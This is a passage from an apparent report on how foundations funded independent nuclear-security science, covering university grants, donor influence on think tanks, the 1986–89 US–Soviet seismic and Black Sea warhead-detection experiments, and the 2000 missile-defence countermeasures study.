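Some of these labels describe the grants only loosely. The larger grant of 2013 was for fellowships, but it also covered part of the salaries of the senior researchers who taught the fellows. The smaller one, $150,000 over four years, kept the journal going and paid for translation from Russian. MacArthur also allowed extra time. It made the 2002 grant for three years but lists it as running for six years and nine months, and the panel's five-year grant ran for eight. A project grant on these terms gave the group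 much of the freedom that people usually want from core support.

Unrestricted money nevertheless came late. The program was 44 years old in 2018, when it received $2.8 million, the first grant that the foundation describes as general operating support. The second, in 2022, was partly meant to give the group time to find other funders as MacArthur left the field. Unrestricted money is particularly useful when a funder leaves because it can cover whichever salary loses its funding first, but a group that gets it only then has had no chance to build up a reserve in the good years.

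### An endowment at Cornell

Ford had tried in the 1970s to make its support permanent. Its first grant to Cornell's Peace Studies Program was running out in 1978, and the foundation offered a $500,000 endowment if the university added $250,000. The fund would support the program for ten years and then continue permanently.

Ford knew that the endowment income would not be enough. At a yield of 5 per cent, $750,000 produces $37,500 a year, less than half of the $80,000 a year that the first grant had provided. So Ford set a second condition, which Cornell accepted, that the university pay the program $30,000 a year on top of the endowment income, with the sum rising over time. Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, added in his letter to Bundy that the university would look for additional endowment to protect the yield against inflation.

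Cornell never made the annual payments, according to Evangelista. Reppy came across the commitment some years later, and in 1983 a university vice-president drafted a memorandum suggesting that Cornell might be "delinquent" on Rhodes's promise to look for more endowment. Later attempts to get administrators to acknowledge the university's obligations also failed. The program received office space and some administrative help, but both shrank over the years. Adjusted for inflation alone, the unpaid $30,000 a year would have been nearly $150,000 a year by 2025.

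The agreement was unclear about increases, tying them both to inflation and to growth in the university's operating budget. But a clearer formula would have changed little, because nobody was checking. Bundy left Ford in 1979, the year after Rhodes wrote to him, and the foundation later turned to other causes. The people best placed to complain worked for the university that owed the money.

Harvard's centre did better with a simpler agreement. Ford endowed it at the same time, and Harvard gave it permanent offices in its school of government's new building instead of matching the money. The centre moved in that year and is still there. It also gained a second donor, the Belfer family, in 1997. Cornell's endowment was not wasted, since the program and a weekly seminar that Ford's first grant helped pay for have both survived, but the program has had less to spend than Ford and Cornell agreed.

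### When the condition is the subject

Cornell's administrators could ignore a condition because the money had already arrived, but applicants are in a weaker position. Reppy and Catherine Kelleher had run a project on abolishing nuclear weapons, at first with money from Carnegie, and had published a book from it. In 2015 they asked MacArthur for money to continue the project. By Evangelista's account, the foundation's staff told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". They would then have studied how a few nuclear weapons might deter war safely, rather than how states might eliminate them.

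Evangelista's conclusion that MacArthur would not fund research in pursuit of abolition goes too far, because three years later the foundation gave $2.8 million in general support to the Princeton program, whose declared goal is a world free of nuclear weapons. The published accounts of the episode come from the disappointed applicants and a colleague of theirs, and lack the foundation's side. Timing may have mattered as much as ideology. In 2015 MacArthur began its nuclear Big Bet, a large, time-limited programme with one stated goal, which gave staff good reason to steer applicants towards that goal. The applicants still had to change their question or do without the money.

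A grant's stated purpose can also presuppose a conclusion. The foundation describes its 2012 grant to Princeton as informing officials and the public abroad about the "unnecessary costs" and dangers of reprocessing. Von Hippel had reached that view in the 1970s, so MacArthur was paying to spread an existing finding rather than dictating a new one. But the group would have found it awkward to report halfway through that reprocessing had become cheaper. The 2011 grant, to assess the risks of small reactors, left the result open.

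Other donors have set odder terms. A programme officer at the conservative Smith Richardson Foundation asked Evangelista not to acknowledge its support for his book on Russia's wars in Chechnya, which left readers unable to take the donor into account. Government money can also carry restrictions. After WikiLeaks published secret military files in 2010, the Pentagon forbade its grantees to use them or even to read the newspapers that had printed them. Jason Lyall, a political scientist with a Pentagon grant, was then negotiating for air force data on air strikes. A freeze on his authorisation to use declassified data delayed his work for nearly a year.

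Two researchers in Paris, Egeland and Pelopidas, make the broadest published case that donors narrow what experts say. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis* summarises their study of 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and security. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from companies that make nuclear weapons, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or both. Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed analysts and grant managers about the effects of this funding.

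Direct censorship was rare, though one analyst said a major funder had intervened and ended an entire project. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) includes another interviewee's account of an institute that went bankrupt when a government protected by an ally's nuclear weapons withdrew its support. Self-censorship was much more common, and most of the analysts admitted to it. But Egeland and Pelopidas give most weight to donors' power to choose which institutes prosper, which makes it unnecessary for donors to edit their reports.

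The interviews are good evidence that analysts feel this pressure, but weaker evidence of how far it changes what gets published. Every institution in the sample took money from such sources, so there was no comparison group, and most did not disclose the size of the donations. People who already believe in deterrence may also choose to work at institutes that share their view. Egeland and Pelopidas accept that these institutions produce good work and that closeness to government can sometimes help an analyst, but they worry about the make-up of the field as a whole.

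Think tanks had already defended themselves in 2014, after the *New York Times* reported on grants to them from foreign governments. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* (2014) conceded that the newspaper had raised an important issue, but warned that it was putting leading institutions' reputations at risk. Ellen Laipson, president of the Stimson Center, said that her organisation carefully reviewed all its funding and did not serve the interests of any party. Such a review may reveal that a donor has asked for a particular conclusion, but it will not reveal that an analyst decided not to write a paper.

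Steven Miller of Harvard has offered a more practical defence. In 2017 Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from the foundation of Charles Koch, a libertarian industrialist. Cornell's program had decided not to seek Koch's money, partly because his foundation had a reputation for attaching political conditions. Miller told Evangelista that if Harvard's scholars refused the money, less competent or less scrupulous ones might take it. He may be right, but any recipient could use that argument to justify taking money from any donor.

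Arms control organizations can refuse money from nuclear weapons producers. According to Responsible Statecraft (2021), the Federation of American Scientists and the Arms Control Association had taken none in the past year. That makes them more dependent on private foundations, which were not the target of the Paris study. Foundations don't sell nuclear weapons, but they choose their grantees, and in a field with few funders, an expert turned down by one may not find another.

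### Terms that might have worked

The STS universities had to start paying only when MacArthur's payments stopped, and by then the foundation had lost its leverage. Under a better agreement, the university's share of the salary would rise each year while the foundation still had grant money to withhold. The agreement would define a new post as one that did not exist before, start the funding period when the professor arrives, and settle in advance which department will decide on tenure and whether policy reports count toward it. Five to eight years of support is more realistic than three.

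A funder should decide what to count before it sets a target for trainees. A sensible measure is the number still doing technical work on security five years after their funding ended, whoever employs them. If most trainees are likely to leave universities, the budget should include part of their salaries in their first jobs elsewhere.

An endowment needs someone with a reason to enforce it after the donor has lost interest. Ford could have released its capital in instalments, each after the university showed it had paid its own share, and sent the terms to the program's staff as well as the president's office. It could also have named another university to receive the fund if Cornell defaulted, giving that university a reason to read the accounts every year. Some universities would refuse such a clause, and the donor would then know how far to trust their promise.

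Conditions on subject matter are the hardest to remove by changing a grant's terms. A grant letter can guarantee the grantee's right to publish without approval and to name the donor, and it can set a question without prescribing the answer. Core support also lets the grantee choose the question. But these terms don't help an applicant whose proposal the foundation's staff have already redirected. A foundation could set aside a small part of its budget for work that contradicts its own strategy and let outsiders choose the recipients. Reppy and Kelleher's 2015 proposal would have been an obvious candidate for such funding.

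## Funding a verification experiment: the US–Soviet projects of 1986 to 1989

Foundations usually pay independent scientists to calculate, write and teach, but in the late 1980s several paid for fieldwork. The American government maintained that nobody could yet verify a ban on nuclear tests, and it showed little interest in testing whether that was true. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with its own lawyers and a few scientists, therefore put seismometers around the main Soviet test site in 1986. In 1989 it took a radiation detector aboard a Soviet warship and placed it above a nuclear warhead.

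The instruments worked both times. Whether the results influenced either government is much less certain, partly because most accounts come from participants.

### Estimating a yield from thousands of kilometres away

The dispute was over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to set off underground nuclear explosions larger than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but both said they were keeping to it. Foreign seismic stations could easily detect an explosion that large, but they had more trouble telling 140 kilotons from 190. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

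As van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain, seismologists make the estimate in two steps. They first measure the P wave, a compression wave that travels through the body of the Earth and usually arrives before the others. Its magnitude is

m = log(a/T) + C

where a is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle of the wave, in seconds, and C corrects for the change in the wave with distance. After averaging the magnitudes from several stations, they find the yield Y, in kilotons, from a second formula:

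m = A + B log Y + bias correction

The United States derived the constants A and B from explosions of known yield, using its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction allows for differences in the rock beneath each site. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the wave's energy. The mantle under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, absorbs far less, so an identical explosion there produces a larger signal. American officials had an early warning of this problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test on an Alaskan island.

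The United States classified its values for A and B, so the numbers here are invented to show the size of the problem. If A were 4, B were 0.75, and the rock at Semipalatinsk added 0.3 to the magnitude, an explosion of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 4 + (0.75 × 2.18) + 0.3, or about 5.93. An analyst working back from 5.93 would get very different yields depending on how much they subtracted for the rock.

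| Bias correction subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | About 375 kilotons |
| 0.15 | About 240 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 150 kilotons |

In 1977 scientific advisers to the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests agreed that its yield estimates needed a bias correction. They recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test, and American practice was close to this recommendation. As a result, legal tests near the 150-kiloton limit looked like violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above the limit, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal.

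### Three stations in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, suspended nuclear testing in the summer of 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, saying among other things that nobody could check whether he had stopped.

The participants remember the experiment's origin differently. Frank von Hippel of Princeton credits Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and advised Gorbachev. In the interview *Scientist-to-Scientist Cooperation and the Origins of the US–Russia HEU Agreement*, von Hippel recalls Velikhov suggesting on a bus in Copenhagen that a non-governmental group might monitor the moratorium. Thomas Cochran, the physicist who ran NRDC's nuclear work, had been trying to count secret American tests and wanted seismometers around the Nevada site. In *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*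 (2026), Cochran says he realised that nobody would fund such a one-sided effort, and a colleague suggested placing seismometers in both countries.

Von Hippel helped bring the two men together at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Other groups were interested, but a seismologist at the US Geological Survey would never have got permission from the administration, and an international group of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States joined the moratorium. NRDC had brought its chairman, who could commit the organisation on the spot, and he signed an agreement with Velikhov on 28 May.

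Velikhov wanted the Americans back within about a month, and NRDC had neither seismologists nor the money to pay them. Cochran (1987) says in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. Nearly forty years later he recalled walking into a meeting of funders in New York and leaving with half a million dollars from each of three foundations, which he did not name. That would be $1.5 million rather than $1 million, and he may have been counting pledges that arrived later. More than 100 individuals also gave money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification*. By November, NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put its first-year costs at $2.4 million. That is not far below the roughly $3 million that MacArthur later gave Cornell over eight years.

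NRDC kept its costs down by borrowing its first instruments from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Scripps also supplied many of the seismologists, then began buying more than $600,000 of better equipment. The Soviet side drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, built vaults and laid power lines. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk on 9 July 1986, and two more were running by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

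### What the hosts would not allow

When the American team reached Moscow with 20 tons of equipment, officials told the team it could not travel to the region of the test site. Cochran got the decision reversed by signing a memorandum stating that "the recording of the tests of nuclear weapons is not necessary" to the research. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and from then on a military officer flew to each station a few days before every explosion and sealed the instruments. Getting the teams back afterwards to restart the instruments was hard, and in the first weeks the stations were off about half the time.

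The experiment therefore never measured the Soviet explosions that the two governments were arguing about. Cochran replied that the experiment's main purpose was to show that a network could catch secret tests, and pointed out that NRDC was now receiving advance notice of explosions that Moscow had never announced before. The stations showed what the equipment could do in Kazakhstan, but a host that can switch off the instruments can hide tests, so a treaty would have had to guarantee that the equipment stayed on.

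The Reagan administration told Soviet seismologists that they could visit the proposed stations around the Nevada site only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the measuring technique it preferred. Otherwise they had to leave within seven days. The Soviet side had promised to admit the American scientists even if the United States refused entry to Soviet scientists, as the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* reported, and without that promise the project might have ended there.

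Even with these limits, the stations could help correct the bias. A P wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction. Seismologists could therefore measure that loss by recording American tests in Kazakhstan, then apply it to Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. Cochran said in April 1987 that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

The stations also recorded high-frequency waves and background noise, which largely determine how small an explosion a network can detect. Three seismologists had calculated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even if a country tried to cheat by muffling the explosion in a large cavern. Cochran reported that the early data fitted their assumptions. One of the three, Charles Archambeau, was also the project's chief technical adviser, so this was not an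 independent check on their assumptions.

### The explosions of September 1987

In September 1987, fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the test site. *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1989) lists three purposes: to show how sensitive the stations were, to study how well high-frequency waves travelled through the region, and to compare chemical explosions with nuclear explosions and earthquakes. Cochran later gave the sizes as 10 and 20 tons. Three members of Congress and a group of reporters came to watch. In April 1988, the scientists set off three 10-ton explosions in Nevada, more than 100 kilometres from the stations there.

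A 20-ton explosion is 1/7,500 of the treaty limit. It can help calibrate a network designed to detect very small tests, but it is of little use in telling a 140-kiloton explosion from a 190-kiloton one. To make that distinction, seismologists needed nuclear explosions whose yields the Soviet government had announced. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data once both sides had ratified it, but because the United States did not seek ratification, the exchange did not take place until 1988.

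The day before the team left in July 1986, Cochran told reporters that the existing stations outside the Soviet Union were enough to detect small explosions. If he was right, NRDC was paying for something close to a public demonstration. The project showed that the Soviet Union would let American scientists and their instruments into a closed region, which many in Washington had doubted.

### How uncertainty became an accusation

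While NRDC was installing its seismometers, American officials were telling Congress that seismology was not good enough. They usually said its estimates were accurate to "a factor of two". This means that if many explosions of 150 kilotons were set off, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190.

Pentagon witnesses treated that whole range as room for cheating. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a state cannot choose the error in measurements of its tests. A 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of looking legal and about the same chance of looking like 600 kilotons. In 1988, the head of the US arms control agency went further and treated the inability to verify compliance as evidence of violations. After saying that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, he added, "That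 is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

The factor of two was also out of date. Stations inside the Soviet Union could record surface waves and waves trapped in the crust as well as P waves. If the methods' errors are independent, combining Z methods that are each accurate to a factor of K gives an accuracy of a factor of K^(1/√Z). Two methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5.

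The administration preferred a technique called CORRTEX, which it claimed was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. But at yields near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not do significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

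In 1988 the two governments tested CORRTEX, an American method of measuring yield on site, at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, though American officials insisted the test was legal. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. The CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the technique's stated error, so they did not prove that the United States had cheated. By the same reasoning, similarly uncertain readings of Soviet tests should not have been treated as proof of Soviet cheating.

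CORRTEX also requires the testing country to drill the hole in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test and is useless for verifying a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who hoped to slow progress towards a ban regarded these limitations as "virtues". His account is the best evidence that the misuse was deliberate, because he had worked for the administration. Van der Vink and Paine had interests of their own. Paine worked for NRDC, van der Vink worked for the university consortium that was installing the next set of Soviet stations, and the journal they published in was edited at Princeton.

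### A warhead on the *Slava*

By 1988 another verification dispute was holding up the talks on reducing strategic weapons, this time over long-range nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships. The Soviet government wanted limits on these missiles and said inspectors could check compliance. The US Navy did not want inspectors on its ships, and American officials said such small missiles were too easy to hide. Both sides had agreed in December 1987 to run experiments on the question, but nothing came of the agreement, according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran 2011).

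Velikhov and Cochran decided to run a verification experiment themselves. On 5 July 1989, five American physicists boarded the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The navy had removed all but one of the ship's cruise missiles, and the remaining one carried a nuclear warhead. The director of a Soviet weapons laboratory later told von Hippel that he had objected strenuously and that Gorbachev had overruled him.

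The Americans used a germanium detector. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays of particular energies, and a ray absorbed in a germanium crystal produces an electrical pulse proportional to its energy. Counting the pulses at each energy gives a spectrum whose peaks identify the isotopes. The team placed the detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. The Soviet hosts had allowed ten minutes for recording, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit. Cochran and his colleague Steve Fetter collected data for about 24 minutes by adding time for setup and calibration.

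The spectrum showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Fetter and von Hippel's *Measurements of Radiation from a Soviet Warhead* also reports traces of uranium-232, an artificial isotope, which meant that the Soviet Union had recycled uranium from its plutonium-producing reactors. The team estimated that it could probably have identified the uranium and plutonium from 4 metres away. Cochran later gave a shorter range of about a metre.

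Fetter and von Hippel wrote that the measurements revealed no sensitive information about the warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, compared the spectrum with a library of American designs. Cochran heard that they had worked out the warhead's general type, which he thought harmless to Soviet security. But Fetter and von Hippel's claim depended on the reader having no prior knowledge of warhead design, and the most likely reader is another weapons laboratory.

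The Soviet team took its measurements from further away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) describes a helicopter carrying tubes of helium-3 to count neutrons. Weapons plutonium emits neutrons because it always contains some plutonium-240. The helicopter flew slowly past the ship, and a computer divided the ship's length into ten zones and reported a source in any zone where the count exceeded the natural background by three standard deviations.

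On a pass at about 30 metres, the system recorded 6.9 neutrons a second above the background from the zone with the missile, well over the threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it recorded 2.92, just above the threshold of 2.73. On the closer pass another zone, near the end of the ship, was also slightly above its threshold, and the scientists marked it "may be". They knew where the missile was, so this was not a blind test. They also disclosed that Soviet helicopters had used the system on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979 and detected nuclear weapons on several of them. That claim is hard to check because the US Navy never confirms whether its ships carry nuclear weapons.

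All these results depended on the warhead sitting in an unshielded tube above the deck, where nobody had tried to hide it. The uranium-235 rays that the Americans detected travel only about a millimetre through lead on average, so five millimetres of lead would stop more than 99 per cent of them. Neutrons and higher-energy rays penetrate further, but Cochran concluded that a shielded warhead, or one near a ship's reactor, would be exceedingly difficult to find with detectors of this kind. The experiment supported the Soviet claim that inspectors could confirm a declared warhead, but it did little to answer the American objection about hidden ones.

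### Taking warheads apart, and selling the uranium

Several of the scientists on the *Slava* were not surprised by the detectors' range. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists and a committee of Soviet scientists had begun a joint study of how to verify deep cuts in nuclear weapons, led by von Hippel and Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Soviet space research institute. Calculations for the study put the range at which detectors could find an unshielded warhead at tens of metres, whereas a Soviet academician had claimed kilometres.

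Verifying dismantlement was the study's harder problem. An inspector has to confirm that a warhead entered a workshop and that its fissile material came out, without seeing the warhead's design. The scientists worked out procedures that included tags based on the radiation "fingerprint" of each warhead or its sealed container. But Cochran and Paine (1992) complained in Senate testimony that the Department of Energy had kept its own laboratory experts away from the meetings until December 1991, because dismantlement was not on the administration's agenda.

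By then the Soviet Union was breaking up, and the group proposed that Russia and Ukraine verify the removal of the warheads in Ukraine. Soviet defence officials would not agree unless the United States took part, and Washington did not want Russians inspecting American warheads. The Clinton administration later decided that dismantlement could be verified after all and started joint work on it between American and Russian laboratories. Even so, Cochran said in 2026 that the two countries had never had a joint scheme to verify dismantlement.

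People sometimes credit these meetings with a much larger success. From 1993 to 2013 the United States bought 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons, diluted for use as reactor fuel. Thomas Neff, a physicist who had once taken von Hippel's classes at Stanford, proposed the purchase in the *New York Times* in October 1991. That month he put it to Viktor Mikhailov, a senior official in the Soviet nuclear ministry, at a workshop that NRDC and the Federation organised in Washington. Mikhailov, a chain smoker, was standing in the corridor because the organisers did not want him smoking in the meeting room.

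Von Hippel thinks he introduced Neff to Mikhailov but isn't certain. He had invited Neff because Neff happened to contact him shortly before the workshop, which he calls "completely coincidental". He credits Neff with the idea and says he only witnessed what followed. Mikhailov was already used to Americans when he met Neff, because he had attended the Moscow workshop in 1986 and had worked with American weapons scientists on the Joint Verification Experiment, a government project.

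Governments were also needed to turn the conversation into a contract. Jeffrey Hughes, a former American official who interviewed von Hippel, says declassified records show that Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, raised the sale with President Bush in February 1992. Velikhov had already briefed Bush's national security adviser. Years of foundation-supported contacts can reasonably be credited with the meeting at which the idea reached a Russian official who could use it, but not with the purchase itself, since Neff had published his proposal and might have reached Moscow by another route.

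### Did the experiments change anything?

The participants make large claims for the project. NRDC wrote that the first stations led the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. Von Hippel repeats Velikhov's story that Gorbachev, facing a hostile Politburo (the Soviet leadership's inner council), began to say that the Americans might have to stay away, and Velikhov told him, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The Russian geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, call the project one of the brightest pages in their science's history and conclude that private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot.

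There are several reasons for doubt. Congress dropped the cut-off before the end of the year. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, while American seismologists were in Kazakhstan, and the United States had never stopped. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal by members of Congress for twelve government seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. Soviet consent was not entirely new either. Moscow had accepted an American seismic station in 1979, but Washington withdrew the offer after the invasion of Afghanistan.

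After the Black Sea experiment, Cochran wrote to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggesting that both navies store their tactical nuclear weapons ashore. Powell refused, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, the leaders of both countries wanted the weapons removed enough to act without any verification. President Bush ordered them off American surface ships, and Gorbachev followed within days.

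Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to a test ban was that several administrations did not want to stop testing, and that the strategy of delay worked. If doubts about verification were largely a pretext, proving that verification was possible would not remove the objection. It could only make the pretext harder to defend in public and in Congress, which is less than NRDC hoped to achieve.

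The case that private funding had influence is strongest for seismology itself, where a few million dollars opened a Soviet region to seismologists. After the Soviet Union admitted NRDC's team, a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey negotiated a joint programme with the Soviet Academy in 1988, with plans for about 20 stations. Paine, then an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy, drafted legislation that moved oversight and funding of NRDC's own project to the air force.

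### Repeating the experiment

A funder who wanted to repeat this would need to start with a claim that some official has relied on and that an instrument can test. The funder would then have to ask whether anyone who makes the claim would change position if it proved false. If nobody would, the experiment might still be worth funding, but its audience would be the legislature or the press, and the budget should cover bringing them to see it.

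Access has to come next, because a foundation cannot simply buy access to a test site, a warship or a data centre full of AI chips. NRDC got in because Velikhov could reach Gorbachev and was willing to act before he had every permission. Money has to be ready at about the same time. A foundation whose board meets twice a year could not have arranged a grant in the time Velikhov allowed, but it could have approved one in advance, payable when the host signed.

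The scientists also need their own government not to stop them. Before going to Moscow, Cochran and his chairman briefed the State Department and received a letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. They later got an export licence in little more than a week. Visas for the Soviet scientists took far longer, and a grant should allow for such delays.

A project can borrow specialists and instruments from an established laboratory, as NRDC did from Scripps. Spare instruments are useful, as one of the two germanium detectors bought for the *Slava* experiment failed on the journey to Yalta.

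A funder should give the terms of measurement as much attention as the budget. Cochran spent $70,000 on germanium detectors after Velikhov assured him he could use them on a real warhead, but he did not think to ask for how long, and he learned of the ten-minute limit only the night before the measurement. Before paying for equipment, a funder should want written agreement on the recording time, the right to publish the data and any periods of shutdown. It should also press for a blind trial, which neither project included. In such a trial, the hosts sometimes remove or shield the object and the scientists have to say which.

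Someone also has to take over the instruments after an experiment ends. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, NRDC's stations met the specifications of a global seismic network that American universities were already planning. This made the stations easier to hand over. The Black Sea experiment produced a published spectrum but left no equipment in place, and no government agency continued the measurements.

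## Funding technical scrutiny of government programmes

A physicist can check many official claims without visiting a test site. A government that wants money for a weapon or a nuclear plant usually publishes budget requests, test results and descriptions of the equipment, often in enough detail to work out whether the equipment would do what officials promise. Foundations have funded this kind of scrutiny since the 1980s. In 2007, MacArthur's reviewers counted one example among the clearest successes of the STS Initiative.

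The scientists begin with a claim that a decision depends on, preferably a decision with a set date. They collect the published data, do the calculation and publish enough of their working for an opponent to repeat it. Then they take a short version to congressional staff, who have to advise on a budget line and seldom have a physicist in the office. Campaigning groups take the result to reporters and to members of Congress whom the scientists don't know. A foundation may have to fund the campaigning as well as the technical work, because people who can do the calculation well are often poor campaigners.

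### Missile defence: a pledge and a calculation

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme intended to protect the United States from a large Soviet missile attack, partly with weapons in space. Physicists at Cornell, some of them with MacArthur support, argued that it would not work and that trying to build it would still be dangerous because it would hinder cuts in nuclear weapons. They organised a boycott with colleagues at the University of Illinois. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top 20 physics departments had pledged not to work on the programme, as had most of the faculty in 120 other physics and engineering departments.

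The pledge showed Congress how many qualified people doubted the programme, but it was not evidence about whether a laser could destroy a missile. It also publicly committed the signatories to one side of a question that they might later have to judge. The Clinton administration ended the initiative after ten years and $30 billion, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, which may explain the decision at least as well as anything the physicists said.

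The Pentagon's next plan, designed in the late 1990s, was smaller and easier to analyse. The system was meant to stop a few tens of missiles from a state such as North Korea, and President Clinton was due to decide in autumn 2000 whether to begin building it. In April 2000, eleven physicists and engineers assembled by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT published a long technical assessment of the system. Seven foundations helped pay for the assessment, including Carnegie, MacArthur, Ford and Ploughshares.

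In *Countermeasures*, Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) examined how a country capable of building a long-range missile could get past the Pentagon's missile defence system. They worked entirely from open literature, including news reports, congressional briefings and official statements. They could be specific because the Pentagon had already chosen its interceptors and sensors. They also assumed that every component would work as designed, which was generous because the second of the system's two intercept tests had just missed.

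### Why a balloon can hide a warhead

The interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead by hitting it above the atmosphere, during the long middle part of its flight when the rocket has burned out. To do that, it has to know which object is the warhead. Weight is no help in space. The force of gravity on an object is proportional to its mass m, and dividing the force by the mass gives the acceleration, so the mass cancels:

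acceleration = (GMm/r²)/m = GM/r²

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and r is the distance from its centre. A warhead and an empty balloon that leave the missile together at the same velocity will therefore follow the same path.

Air makes a difference because drag does not grow with mass. It slows an object at a rate of

deceleration = ρv²CA/(2m)

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on shape and A the area facing the flow. The balloons that Sessler and colleagues considered were three metres across, and the lightest weighed about half a kilogram. If one balloon held a warhead of, say, 500 kilograms, an empty one of the same size would slow about a thousand times as fast. But the effect becomes large enough to measure only as the objects re-enter the atmosphere, and the Pentagon's goal for the lowest altitude at which the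 kill vehicle could work was 130 kilometres.

The defence would have to rely on how the objects looked to radar and infrared sensors, and the attacker could control that too. Because it is difficult to make a decoy that resembles a warhead, Sessler and colleagues proposed "anti-simulation", in which the attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon so that it resembles a decoy. A thin aluminium coating would keep radar waves out. In sunlight, the attacker could use paint to keep all the balloons near the warhead's temperature. In the Earth's shadow, an empty balloon would cool to about −93°C, so the attacker would need either small heaters or both insulation around the warhead and balloons of slightly different shapes. NASA had put similar balloons into orbit in the 1960s to measure the density of the upper atmosphere.

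A missile could release 50 or more balloons, and the defence would have to shoot at all of them or risk letting the warhead through. Waiting for atmospheric drag to separate the balloons from the warhead would not help much, because the defence would have to launch its interceptors before the balloons reached the atmosphere, without knowing how many targets would remain. Sessler and colleagues found two other countermeasures that would work. An attacker could divide a biological weapon among a hundred or more small bomblets, or cool a nuclear warhead with liquid nitrogen so that it gave off about a millionth as much of the infrared radiation used to guide the kill vehicle.

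### The engineers' reply

Uzi Rubin, who had run Israel's missile defence organisation, checked the report with a small team of missile engineers and circulated a critique that July. Dietz, Fetter and colleagues (2000), in *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"*, quote him as finding the key results "entirely correct if somewhat conservative", but he objected to the assumptions. A folded balloon would have to survive launch around a warhead that was bolted and cabled to the missile, which he thought was far beyond a beginner's ability. He also expected American designers to improve the defence once they saw the countermeasures it faced.

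The paper answered that anyone able to build an intercontinental missile had already solved harder problems, and that American intelligence had in 1999 listed simple balloon decoys among the "readily available" technologies. It explained how to pass the mounting posts through the balloon, using plastic grommets and the kind of flap found in an air mattress. It argued that the United States would probably not see such devices in time to respond, since a country could test most of the parts on the ground.

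Both sides accepted the physics but disagreed about the skill of engineers in countries neither could observe. A flight test might have settled that disagreement, though further calculation would not have. Sessler and colleagues had recommended that an independent team build countermeasures from technology available to such countries and fly them against the interceptor, without telling the defence what to expect. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) found that no test up to 2018 had included realistic decoys. This doesn't prove that the system would fail, but the government could have run tests to answer its critics and did not do so for eighteen years.

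### What the government built anyway

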